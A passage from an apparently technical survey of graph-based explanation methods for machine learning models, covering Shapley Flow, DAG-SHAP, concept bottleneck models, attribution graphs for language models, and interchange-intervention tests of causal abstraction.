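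Wang and colleagues trace the negative sign to magnesium. People with this person's level of serum magnesium are on average older than 40. If magnesium comes first, the initial prediction reflects an older age, and adding the true age then lowers the predicted risk. This reasonably describes how the prediction changes as information is added, but it is very misleading about the effect of ageing.

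The asymmetric value is higher than the independent one because age also raises the predicted risk through blood pressure. Shapley Flow shows the direct link and the path through blood pressure separately. The path is only as credible as the graph. Wang and colleagues say they drew the graph from a limited understanding of the causes involved, and they call it an oversimplification.

### Graphs of the world and graphs of the program

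The survival model receives both age and blood pressure as inputs. The link from age to blood pressure is in people's bodies, not in the model, so blood pressure is not an intermediate variable of the classifier. It becomes one only if we move the explanation boundary to include a rule for predicting blood pressure from age. The resulting explanation is non-shallow, but the added steps come before the classifier and do not explain the decision trees inside it.

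The links in a graph of the program represent the computations the program carries out. We can use this graph to predict what happens when someone edits an input on a form, removes a step or corrects an intermediate value. In the first example, changing X₁ on the form from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, because X₂ stays at 2. We can use a graph of the world to predict what happens when X₁ itself changes and X₂ changes as a result, which lowers the output by 7.

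Applied to a graph of the program, Shapley Flow solves a problem with labelled graphs. In the rain classifier, the path from mild temperature through rain to staying in looks important but carries no effect. Take a hot day with high pressure and high wind as the baseline, where the probability of staying in is 0.40. On the mild day with low pressure and low wind it is 0.60. Shapley Flow divides the difference like this:

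- low pressure → rain: +0.61
- mild temperature → rain: 0
- rain → stay in: +0.61
- mild temperature → stay in: −0.21
- low wind → stay in: −0.21

The link from temperature to rain is a dummy, so it gets zero. We can check every link in this graph against the code.

A graph of the world has no such check. Data that follow X₂ = 2X₁ also follow X₁ = X₂/2. If someone drew the arrow from X₂ to X₁, Shapley Flow would give that link a credit of 1 and report a total effect of 7 for X₂. The model and the data would be the same, and the credits crossing each boundary would still add up to 7. Heskes and colleagues make the same point with causal graphs that share one data distribution but require different explanations.

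The choice of graph depends on what the user wants to know. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum wanted to explain the program alone. Heskes and colleagues also wanted to include how features affect one another in the world. In one of their examples, a model predicted 6,117 bicycle rentals in Washington for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, when the temperature was about 13 °C on both days. Independent values gave almost the same explanation for both predictions, while causal values also gave credit to the season, because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

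The two kinds of question are easy to confuse in discrimination cases. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours. The large asymmetric value means that sex is informative by way of these other features, not that the network relies heavily on the entry for sex.

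*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares SHAP with a causal analysis of US data on credit applications. The causal analysis attributes 1.9 percentage points of the denial rate to a direct effect of race and 6.1 points to an indirect effect through variables such as credit score. SHAP attributes only 0.8 points to race, and the paper concludes that SHAP understates the direct effect. But the causal figures estimate the effect of race on lending decisions, while the SHAP figure describes a classifier trained to predict those decisions. A classifier can rely little on the race input even if lenders discriminate, so 0.8 may be accurate for the classifier, but it is not a sound estimate of discrimination by lenders.

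Users need a way to obtain a world graph. *shapr* (2025), a software package for asymmetric and causal Shapley values, requires a partial causal order of the features. For causal values, the user must also specify whether features at the same level are correlated because of a hidden common cause. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, a standard tool for causal discovery. It measures each path by multiplying the average effects along its links, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the path through X₂ in our first example. These products can fail when the links are not linear, as the path from temperature through rain shows. Frye and colleagues also warn that causal discovery methods vary greatly in performance.

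### DAG-SHAP

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that intervene on whole variables, because setting a variable to its actual value combines everything it inherited from its causes with whatever it added itself.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with an example. Train A is late and delays train B, which delays train C. To find what B itself contributed, we should compare the actual delay of C with a case in which B passed on the delay from A and added none of its own, not with a case in which B was on time.

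DAG-SHAP, the method of Sun and colleagues, intervenes on individual links by fixing the value that one variable passes to another, without changing the first variable's other links. A link's score is the average change in the expected output when the method fixes that link, taken over all orders in which each variable's incoming links come before its outgoing links. A variable's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing links.

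For our first example, DAG-SHAP gives X₁ → f a score of 1, X₁ → X₂ a score of 6 and X₂ → f a score of 0. The last score is 0 because X₂ adds nothing of its own once it has received X₁'s value. The totals for X₁ and X₂ are 7 and 0, which add up to the output, unlike the 7 and 6 from Shapley Flow. However, breaking X₂ → f would lower the output by 6, even though its score is 0. Shapley Flow is better for seeing how an effect travels.

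Sun and colleagues support their critique with a model that returns the larger of X₁ and X₂. X₁ is random between 0 and 1, and X₂ is X₁ plus an independent random amount between 0 and 1. The input to explain is X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. Intervening on whole variables gives X₁ a score of 3/4 and X₂ a score of 5/4. DAG-SHAP gives them 3/2 and 1/2, and Sun and colleagues argue that X₁ deserves the higher score because it also affects the output through X₂.

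These figures mix two baselines, starting from an output of 0 but averaging over random values of X₁ and U in the later steps. By DAG-SHAP's definition, they should start from the average output, which is 1. With that correction, whole-variable interventions give 1/4 and 3/4, and DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each variable. The equal scores make sense because X₂ is always at least as large as X₁, so the output is X₁ + U, and both terms are half a unit above average. The critique of whole-variable interventions still holds, but the claim that X₁ deserves more credit than X₂ is incorrect.

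DAG-SHAP also differs from asymmetric values, which always introduce a cause before its effects. Suppose f = X₁ × X₂, X₂ = X₁ + U, and both X₁ and U rise from 0 to 1, so the output rises from 0 to 2. Asymmetric values credit X₁ and X₂ with 1 each. DAG-SHAP also considers orders in which X₂ reaches f before the direct link from X₁ does. In those orders X₁ gets credit for multiplying the whole of X₂, so its score rises to 4/3 and the score of X₂ falls to 2/3.

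Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow can't credit a variable in the middle of a graph for its own contribution, since all credit starts at variables without causes. Wang and colleagues had already addressed this by giving every variable in the nutrition graph its own noise variable for whatever the other variables don't explain. In the example with the larger of two variables, Shapley Flow also gives 1/2 to X₁ and 1/2 to U if we add U to the graph. DAG-SHAP has a practical advantage because it needs only the distribution of each variable given its causes, not the value of the noise for each case.

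In the experiments, DAG-SHAP was closest to the benchmark on all three datasets. The table compares its mean absolute error with that of the best alternative.

| Dataset | Model | DAG-SHAP | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 4 features | neural network | 6.84 | 19.80 (independent) |
| Synthetic, 4 features | boosted trees | 4.21 | 21.30 (independent) |
| Census income, 6 features | neural network | 0.12 | 0.21 (causal) |
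| Census income, 6 features | boosted trees | 0.40 | 0.52 (causal) |
| Wages, 3 features | neural network | 0.08 | 0.27 (independent) |
| Wages, 3 features | boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.41 (causal) |

The benchmark favours DAG-SHAP. To build it, Sun and colleagues split each variable that has several outgoing links into copies with one link each, computed asymmetric causal values for the copies, and added up the values. When every variable has a single outgoing link, these values equal DAG-SHAP's scores. The experiment therefore shows that DAG-SHAP follows its own principle and that other methods don't. It did not include Shapley Flow, the most similar method.

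### The cost of large graphs

An exact calculation has to cover every permitted order, so both methods sample orders at random. Shapley Flow needs only one order for linear models, because the order makes no difference. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orders for the survival model.

Shapley Flow can need a lot of computation for even a single order, because its depth-first search follows every path from the starting variables to the output. A graph of 20 variables where each one links to all the later ones has 190 links but 262,144 paths from the first variable to the last. DAG-SHAP fixes each link once per order, so its computation grows with the number of links.

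Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on a graph with 100 features and 200 links. Sampling 128 orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 parallel threads, or about two hours of processor time. Two independent runs differed by 5.17% on average. With 384 orders, the difference fell to 3.71%.

The published pseudocode is impractical to run as written on the test graph. It shuffles the links at random and discards any order in which a link out of a variable comes before a link into it. The test graph consists of 25 copies of a small graph in which one shuffle in nine is valid, so a shuffle of the whole graph has about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of being valid. Reproducing this requires a program that constructs valid orders directly.

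## Finding intermediate variables inside neural networks

The methods described so far start from a graph whose variables have names, such as rain and pressure. A neural network also computes intermediate variables, but they have no names and there are far too many to show. The last layer of filters in VGG16, an image classifier, produces 100,352 numbers for every picture, 196 from each of its 512 filters.

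Naming a network's internal variables after training is difficult because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is probably because networks have too few neurons to give each concept they represent its own. Researchers can group neurons and describe each group, train the classifier to use concepts named in advance, or learn a new set of variables from the activations.

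### Grouping neurons and filters

Two methods from 2018 already assigned credit to neurons inside a network. *How Important Is a Neuron?*, by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, introduced neuron conductance, which divides each input's credit among the neurons of a hidden layer. Each share amounts to credit for a two-link path, from an input to a neuron to the output. Influence-directed explanations, by Leino, Sen and colleagues, measure each neuron's average effect on a chosen output over a chosen set of inputs, then show what the most influential neurons respond to.

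Albini and colleagues build a labelled graph from such neurons. Their method, deep argumentative explanation, has three steps:

1. Choose the nodes, which can be single neurons or groups, and link two nodes if the network has a path from one to the other.
2. Label the links, for example as support or attack, and calculate a strength for each node.
3. Choose which nodes to show, and find a picture or text to represent each one.

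The main example is a network that sorts news articles into four topics. It has 20 filters, each of which slides along the text and responds to certain phrases of two, three or four words. The network uses only each filter's strongest response. The graph's three levels are the words, the filters and the predicted topic.

To label the links, Albini and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it backwards, giving each node a share in proportion to its contribution:

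relevance passed from j to i = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × relevance of j

Here aᵢ is the activation of i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its link to j. A link is a support if i contributes positively to j, and an attack if it contributes negatively.

Suppose filter A contributes +6 to the score for "business" and filter B contributes −2, for a total of 4. A's activation is 2, the sum of +3 from the word "shares" and −1 from the word "match". Dividing A's relevance of 6 between the words in these proportions gives 9 to "shares" and −3 to "match". If "shares" is also the only word that activates B, it receives B's −2 as well.

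A shallow explanation would give only the totals, 7 for "shares" and −3 for "match". The three-level graph shows that "shares" counts in favour of business through A and against it through B.

Real graphs are larger. The graph for one article had 73 nodes, so Albini and colleagues display only the three strongest supporters and the three strongest attackers. Since a filter has no name, they represent it with a word cloud of the training phrases that activate it most. Clicking a word cloud highlights the words in the article that support or attack that filter.

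For pictures, the network is VGG16, and the intermediate nodes are the 512 filters of its last convolutional layer. The full graph can have more than 1.4 million nodes, but the display shows eight filters. The software represents each filter with an artificial image generated to activate it as strongly as possible. In one example, the network recognises an electric guitar, and one of the strongest filters seems to respond to the strings.

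Their classifier for criminal records has only eight hidden neurons, so the graph includes all of them. The graph also has a third label, critical support, for links whose removal would reduce the target's activation to zero or below. These resemble the critical links in Bayesian network classifiers because both describe what would happen after a specific change.

Preparing the pictures of VGG16's filters took up to 2 hours and 35 minutes, but the software does this only once. After that, a single explanation took 4.35 seconds for VGG16 and less than a millisecond for the criminal records.

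The main weakness is the choice of nodes. In the VGG16 graph, one link runs from a pixel to a filter in the last filter layer, skipping the twelve filter layers before it. The next runs from that filter to the class, skipping two more hidden layers. The explanation is non-shallow, but it still leaves out most of the computation. The filters also may not be meaningful variables. If a word cloud mixes phrases about unrelated subjects, the reader learns that the article activated the filter but not what the filter detected.

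### Concept bottleneck models

One can avoid the naming problem by choosing the intermediate variables before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of such a model predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second part predicts the label from those concepts alone. To grade arthritis in a knee X-ray, for example, the first part estimates signs that a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the second part computes the grade from these estimates.

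Developers can train the two parts separately or together. Training them together minimises

label error + λ × sum of the concept errors

where a larger λ makes the model put more weight on getting the concepts right.

Each path in the resulting explanation has two links, one from the input to a concept and one from the concept to the label. Users can also correct the model's concept estimates. For example, a doctor who sees no bone spurs can overwrite the model's estimate, and the second part of the model then recomputes the grade.

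A drawback of concept bottleneck models is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training data. The list of concepts may also omit something that the final label depends on. The model then either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in its concept scores, a fault known as concept leakage. In the original experiments, concept bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network on knee X-rays but somewhat less accurate at identifying bird species. The part that computes the concept scores is still an ordinary neural network, so the explanation doesn't cover how the model found bone spurs in the pixels.

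In the basic design, the concepts do not affect one another. If the doctor changes "bone spurs" from absent to present, the estimate for a narrowed joint stays the same, even if the two usually occur together. Two designs published in 2025 add links between concepts:

- Causal concept graph models, by Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, learn a directed graph over the concepts and the label. Correcting one concept then changes the others that the model computes from it.
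- Causally reliable concept bottleneck models, by De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, construct the graph from data and from background knowledge such as scientific papers.

Explanations of these models can contain longer paths, like those of a chain classifier. The links between concepts are part of the program, so we can use them to predict what a correction will do, even if causation in real knees runs the other way.

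### Learning features from activations

A large language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and whose output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each token is a class, so a model that continues a sentence with "Austin" has chosen one class out of many thousands. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that such a model needs, so researchers try to learn the intermediate variables from the trained model.

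Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that Anthropic developed. Language models usually alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and neuron layers, which process the information at each position. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the neuron layers using new variables called features. The features of layer l have the activations

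a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) × x(l))

where x(l) is the model's internal state at that layer, E(l) is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The reconstructed output of neuron layer l adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) × a(1) + … + D(l→l) × a(l)

where each D is another table of learned weights. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. With few features active at a time, each one is more likely to have a single recognisable meaning. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers name a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

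They then trace the links for one prompt at a time. They freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run, along with the factors that the model uses to rescale its internal state. Wherever the features fail to reproduce a layer's output exactly, they add an error term to make up the difference. The adjusted model has exactly the original outputs for that prompt, and the input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions. The link from feature s to feature t is

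A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

so a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to its target.

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Automatic pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

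### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model could have done the same, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

Word-level attribution can't show whether the model identified the state before answering "Austin". It can divide the credit for that answer only among the words of the prompt, and most of it would presumably go to "Dallas" and "capital". "Texas" is not in the prompt, so it cannot appear in the explanation. A model that looked up the answer in one step could receive the same attributions as a model that identified the state first.

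The attribution graph includes groups of features for Texas and for two kinds of output, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Its main links are:

- Dallas → Texas
- capital → say a capital
- Texas → say Austin
- say a capital → say Austin
- say Austin → the output "Austin"

The graph also has shortcuts. The features for Texas and "say a capital" raise the probability of "Austin" directly, and some links run from Dallas features to Austin features without passing through Texas. So the model used two-step reasoning and a more direct association at the same time.

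Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model produced something other than a capital.

They also replaced Texas with California inside the model. They used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the features that represent California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the new answer came from the change to the intermediate variable. This is the same kind of intervention as changing "rain" to "no rain" in the chain classifier while leaving the weather alone.

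The swap shows that the model can use its representation of the state to choose a capital, but not how much the original answer depended on the representation of Texas, because the shortcuts from Dallas were also active. Similar swaps with places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that those features fit less naturally into this computation.

Graphs can also separate routes that start from the same inputs. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same because it came from the other route. Attributions to "36" and "59" would not show that there are two routes.

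An output can have a cause outside the prompt. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 study of Google's Gemma 3 27B, researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's internal state and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so attributions to its words could not identify the vector as the cause of a "yes". The model's features reveal a path of two attacks. The injection activates early features that suppress later "gate" features, and the gate features promote the answer "No". Returning the most important gate features to their usual values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

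### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples, including the Dallas case, from these successes. They say that even in these examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the features reproduce the model imperfectly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a smaller, 18-layer model on features alone, without error terms. This version's most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence.

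Error terms make the outputs match, but they have no meaning and no incoming links, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example graph, features and words accounted for 80% of the important inputs to nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, because a single error term breaks the whole path.

The graphs also don't show why attention moved information between words, only what information it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and it correctly continued with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect the word matters mainly by directing attention to the other words, which the method can't show.

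The length of a chain depends partly on the tool used to find it. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a path of seven links consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model has this loop, the shorter graph misrepresents it. The number of links in an attribution graph is therefore not a reliable count of the steps in a model's computation.

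Learning new features may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced links between ordinary neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects. On the task with cities and state capitals, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Ameisen and colleagues had found that learned features were clearly better than neurons on the measures they used. But neurons are part of the original model, so using them avoids reconstruction error and the need to train a second network, although researchers still have to name what the neurons represent.

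Software can now do some of the naming. *ADAG* (2026) generates descriptions for groups of neurons in state-capital graphs. One group promotes the names of states and capitals in answers to geography questions, while another suppresses correct capitals such as Honolulu. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label graphs of learned features and graphs of neurons for 100 prompts like the Dallas one. Neurons can have positive or negative activations, so its pipeline writes a separate description for each sign.

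### Learning which components matter

A more modest aim is to find which internal components are enough to produce an answer, without naming them. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for each component, which can be an attention head, a neuron, a learned feature or a link between larger parts of the network.

Each training step uses two inputs with different correct answers. The method picks a random number k and turns every component's score s into a weight between 0 and 1:

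α = σ(s + c)

Here σ maps any number into that range, and c is the value that makes the weights add up to k. The component then outputs α times its normal value plus (1 − α) times its value for the other input. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. A larger k raises every weight, so the components in a small set also belong to every larger set.

The version that scores links came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of models and tasks. Its average score was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

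These scores measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one remains when the benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 100% of the components, not how closely those components match the model. A method whose sets always matched the full model would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected sets often produced a much stronger preference for the right answer than the full model did, presumably because they left out components that counted against that answer. In the rain example, a set chosen this way might keep pressure and rain but drop wind and temperature, which both count against staying in. The set would give good reasons for the decision but make it look less close than it was.

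Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit. They propose another measure, compactness, which records how often a set still favors the right answer and gives more weight to small sets. Their method also does well on this measure. But the scores describe a whole task, so explaining a single prediction still requires finding out what the selected components did in that case.

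### Explaining failures on benchmarks

Most published attribution graphs cover short, hand-picked prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, instead examined mistakes that small open models made on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative. They then used a version of relevance propagation adapted to language models to explain the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens.

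Their graphs have one node for each token position at each layer. This avoids training a transcoder and makes long prompts manageable, including those from tasks that average 12,374 tokens. But each node represents everything the model has stored at that position, so the graph shows where information travelled without identifying specific concepts, such as Texas.

They collected 926 failures and kept only those in which substituting the better token corrected the model's output. Between 17.0% and 40.7% of the failures on each benchmark passed this and their other checks. For instruction following, coding and tasks with tools, word-level attribution alone revealed a cause in most of these. Often the model had given too little weight to a relevant word, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any. In a test on 60 failures, masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-ranked tokens was enough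 to change the wrong prediction. Someone who only wants to repair a prompt may therefore not need a graph.

A separate analysis covers 57 failures in instruction following, coding and mathematics. In 23 of them, the words alone did not explain the failure. Tan and colleagues describe the 57 as all the clean cases, but the percentages they report elsewhere imply about 145 clean cases for the same three benchmarks. The 23 cases therefore give only a rough estimate of how often word-level attribution is insufficient.

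In one of these cases, the instructions told the model to repeat a request and then give its answer in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", the opening word of another part of the instructions. Word-level attribution showed strong influences for both the brackets and "First". In the graph, the influence of the brackets rose from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16 and overtook that of "First". "First" then made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the brackets at layers 22 and 24, but "First" ended with the stronger influence. The graph shows where the correct answer lost its lead, but not what the model computed in the later layers.

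Deciding whether a graph explains a failure also takes judgement. Before two annotators discussed their criteria, they agreed on 47.4% to 71.4% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88.2% of the coding cases.

The graphs left many of the mathematical failures unexplained. One model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.40 instead of 1.41. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining the wrong digit may require following the calculation through individual neurons.

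## Checking a graph of internal relations

A graph with the path Dallas → Texas → Austin can be wrong in several ways, each of which needs its own test. The model may have no variable that acts like "Texas", or it may have one that doesn't affect the choice of "Austin". The variable may also affect the choice but represent something else, such as the American South.

| Claim | Test | What failure looks like |
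|---|---|---|
| The variable exists in the model | Give it the value it had on another input | The output does not change as the graph predicts |
| The link carries influence | Replace only the value that passes along the link | The variable at the end of the link stays the same |
| The name fits | Try inputs for which rival names predict different values | The variable follows a rival name |

In the rain classifier, only the links need testing, because the programmer named the rain label and a line of the program computes it. In a neural network, any of the three claims can be false.

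### Interchange interventions

Setting a neuron to an arbitrary value may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. An interchange intervention reduces this risk by using a value recorded on another input. We run the network on a source input s and record the values of a group of neurons G. Then we run it on a base input b, overwrite the values of G with the recorded ones, and continue the run.

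Suppose a graph says that G represents a variable V in some algorithm. Write N(b; G ← G(s)) for the network's output after the swap, and A(b; V ← V(s)) for the algorithm's output after the same swap of V. The graph then predicts that

N(b; G ← G(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s))

for every pair of inputs b and s.

We can try this on a network adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). The network receives two pairs of bits and classifies the pairs as alike if both contain equal bits or both contain different bits. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ and B₂. B₁ is 1 if the bits in the first pair are equal, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

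The network has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. The network outputs "yes" if |p − q| − 0.99(p + q) is zero or less.

In the base input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "no". In the source input 0, 1, 0, 0, the first pair is different. If we set B₁ to its source value, the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". In the network, we copy h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 from the source. Then p = q = 1, the score is −1.98, and the network's output is also "yes".

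The claim that h₁ alone represents B₁ gives the wrong prediction here, because copying only h₁ = 0 changes nothing and the network still outputs "no". The percentage of input pairs for which a claim gives the right prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy. It is 69% (11 of 16 pairs) for h₁ alone and 100% for h₁ and h₂ together. The 69% is less impressive than it looks, because swapping nothing would score 50%.

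### Causal abstraction

These swaps test a general criterion called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the version that fits most graphs. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of neurons. The groups may not overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group. A rule translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. In the example, the rule sets B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂.

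The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i on these groups that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

τ(N after i) = A after ω(i)

where τ translates the network's state and ω translates the intervention. It must make no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every such translation can be broken into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Dropping every intermediate variable leaves a graph of only inputs and outputs, so they treat LIME as a test of a two-variable chain in which only interventions on the input matter. A shallow explanation can therefore be a correct abstraction of a model, though it doesn't describe what happens between input and output.

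Trained networks seldom represent a variable in a separate set of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network trained on a similar task with pairs of objects, in which researchers could not match any groups of neurons to B₁ and B₂. The algorithm fit after they rotated the space of activations, that is, described the layer by weighted sums of its neurons. Researchers can find such a rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps have the predicted effects.

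### Link scores and exhaustive tests

Testing every link is slow because each replacement needs its own run of the model. Arora and colleagues note that a complete account of how n parts act together would take 2ⁿ runs. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared such estimates with exhaustive tests in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that estimates motion in videos. Flyvis has 64 cell types, wired according to maps of the fly's brain. All the contacts from one type to another share a trained strength, so there are 604 connections to test.

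Dhawan used ten trained versions of the model and two behaviours. One was the response to a moving striped pattern. The other was the response to stripes that swap light and dark as they move, which the models see as moving backwards. For each connection j, the effect was

eⱼ = (M − M₋ⱼ) / M

where M is the strength of the behaviour in the intact model and M₋ⱼ is its strength after replacing the signal through j. The main replacement was the connection's average signal over videos with other directions of motion.

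The scores that take little compute came from two methods. Edge attribution patching uses the gradient at the model's normal state, and integrated gradients averages gradients over 20 steps towards a replacement state. Dhawan computed each score twice, once for the replacement used in the tests and once for removing the signal entirely.

| Method | Score designed for | Rank correlation with tested effects | AUROC | True top 20 found in the score's top 20 |
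|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | the replacement used | 0.87 | 0.970 | 13.1 |
| Edge attribution patching | removal | 0.13 | 0.933 | 9.7 |
| Integrated gradients | the replacement used | 0.48 | 0.947 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | removal | 0.06 | 0.918 | 8.8 |

AUROC is the chance that a connection from the true top 20 outscores one from outside it. It stays above 0.9 throughout, so all the scores are good for narrowing 604 connections to a shortlist. But even with the best method, about seven of the 20 highest-scoring connections in a graph would be wrong. The sizes of the scores mean little unless the method and the test use the same replacement.

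Accurate scores for individual connections would still not identify a working circuit. Dhawan kept only the highest-ranked connections, removed the rest, and checked whether the model still responded correctly to eight test videos. Even when the ranking used each connection's true individual effect, the model needed a median of 320 connections to respond correctly.

Dhawan also tried replacing the other connections with their average signals from the same video, but this test was faulty because the averages themselves carried information about the video. It seemed to produce much smaller circuits. In 16 of 20 cases, a small set of connections was enough, with a median size of 4.5. Only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output stage.

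Checking links one at a time can also miss a broken path. On the path from mild temperature through rain, for example, both links are real but no effect reaches the output. To test a path, we have to change the variable at its start, let only the variables on that path respond, and see whether the output changes.

### Several graphs for one network

Different graphs of the same network can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit in it. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for ways to map each one onto the network. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including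 some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

Some of these rivals pass because the test is weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which A and B both copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". If we set B to 0, A still gives the right output, and if we set A to 0, B does. Running each circuit by itself therefore supports {A}, {B} and {A, B} equally, and preferring smaller circuits still leaves {A} and {B} tied.

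Intervening on single parts distinguishes the candidate circuits. If X = 1 and we set A to 0, the full model still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit {A} outputs 0. Only the circuit {A, B} matches the full model under every such intervention. Interventions can still leave more than one candidate, though, since the 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed interchange tests.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a reason. A large network has so many subsets of links that some with little overlap will add up to nearly the same result, and small differences don't change the model's answer if it scores well above the alternatives. The paper proves that such circuits exist.

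Those alternatives may be harmless, but others are not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis choices and got circuits that were not interchangeable in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

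*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This seems right for most practical purposes. If two graphs predict different results for an intervention, one can run the intervention and see what happens. If they predict the same results for every intervention that matters to the user, the user can work with either. But the reply doesn't justify saying that a graph shows how the model reached its answer when a rival graph that has passed the same tests describes different steps.

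### Mappings that fit any algorithm

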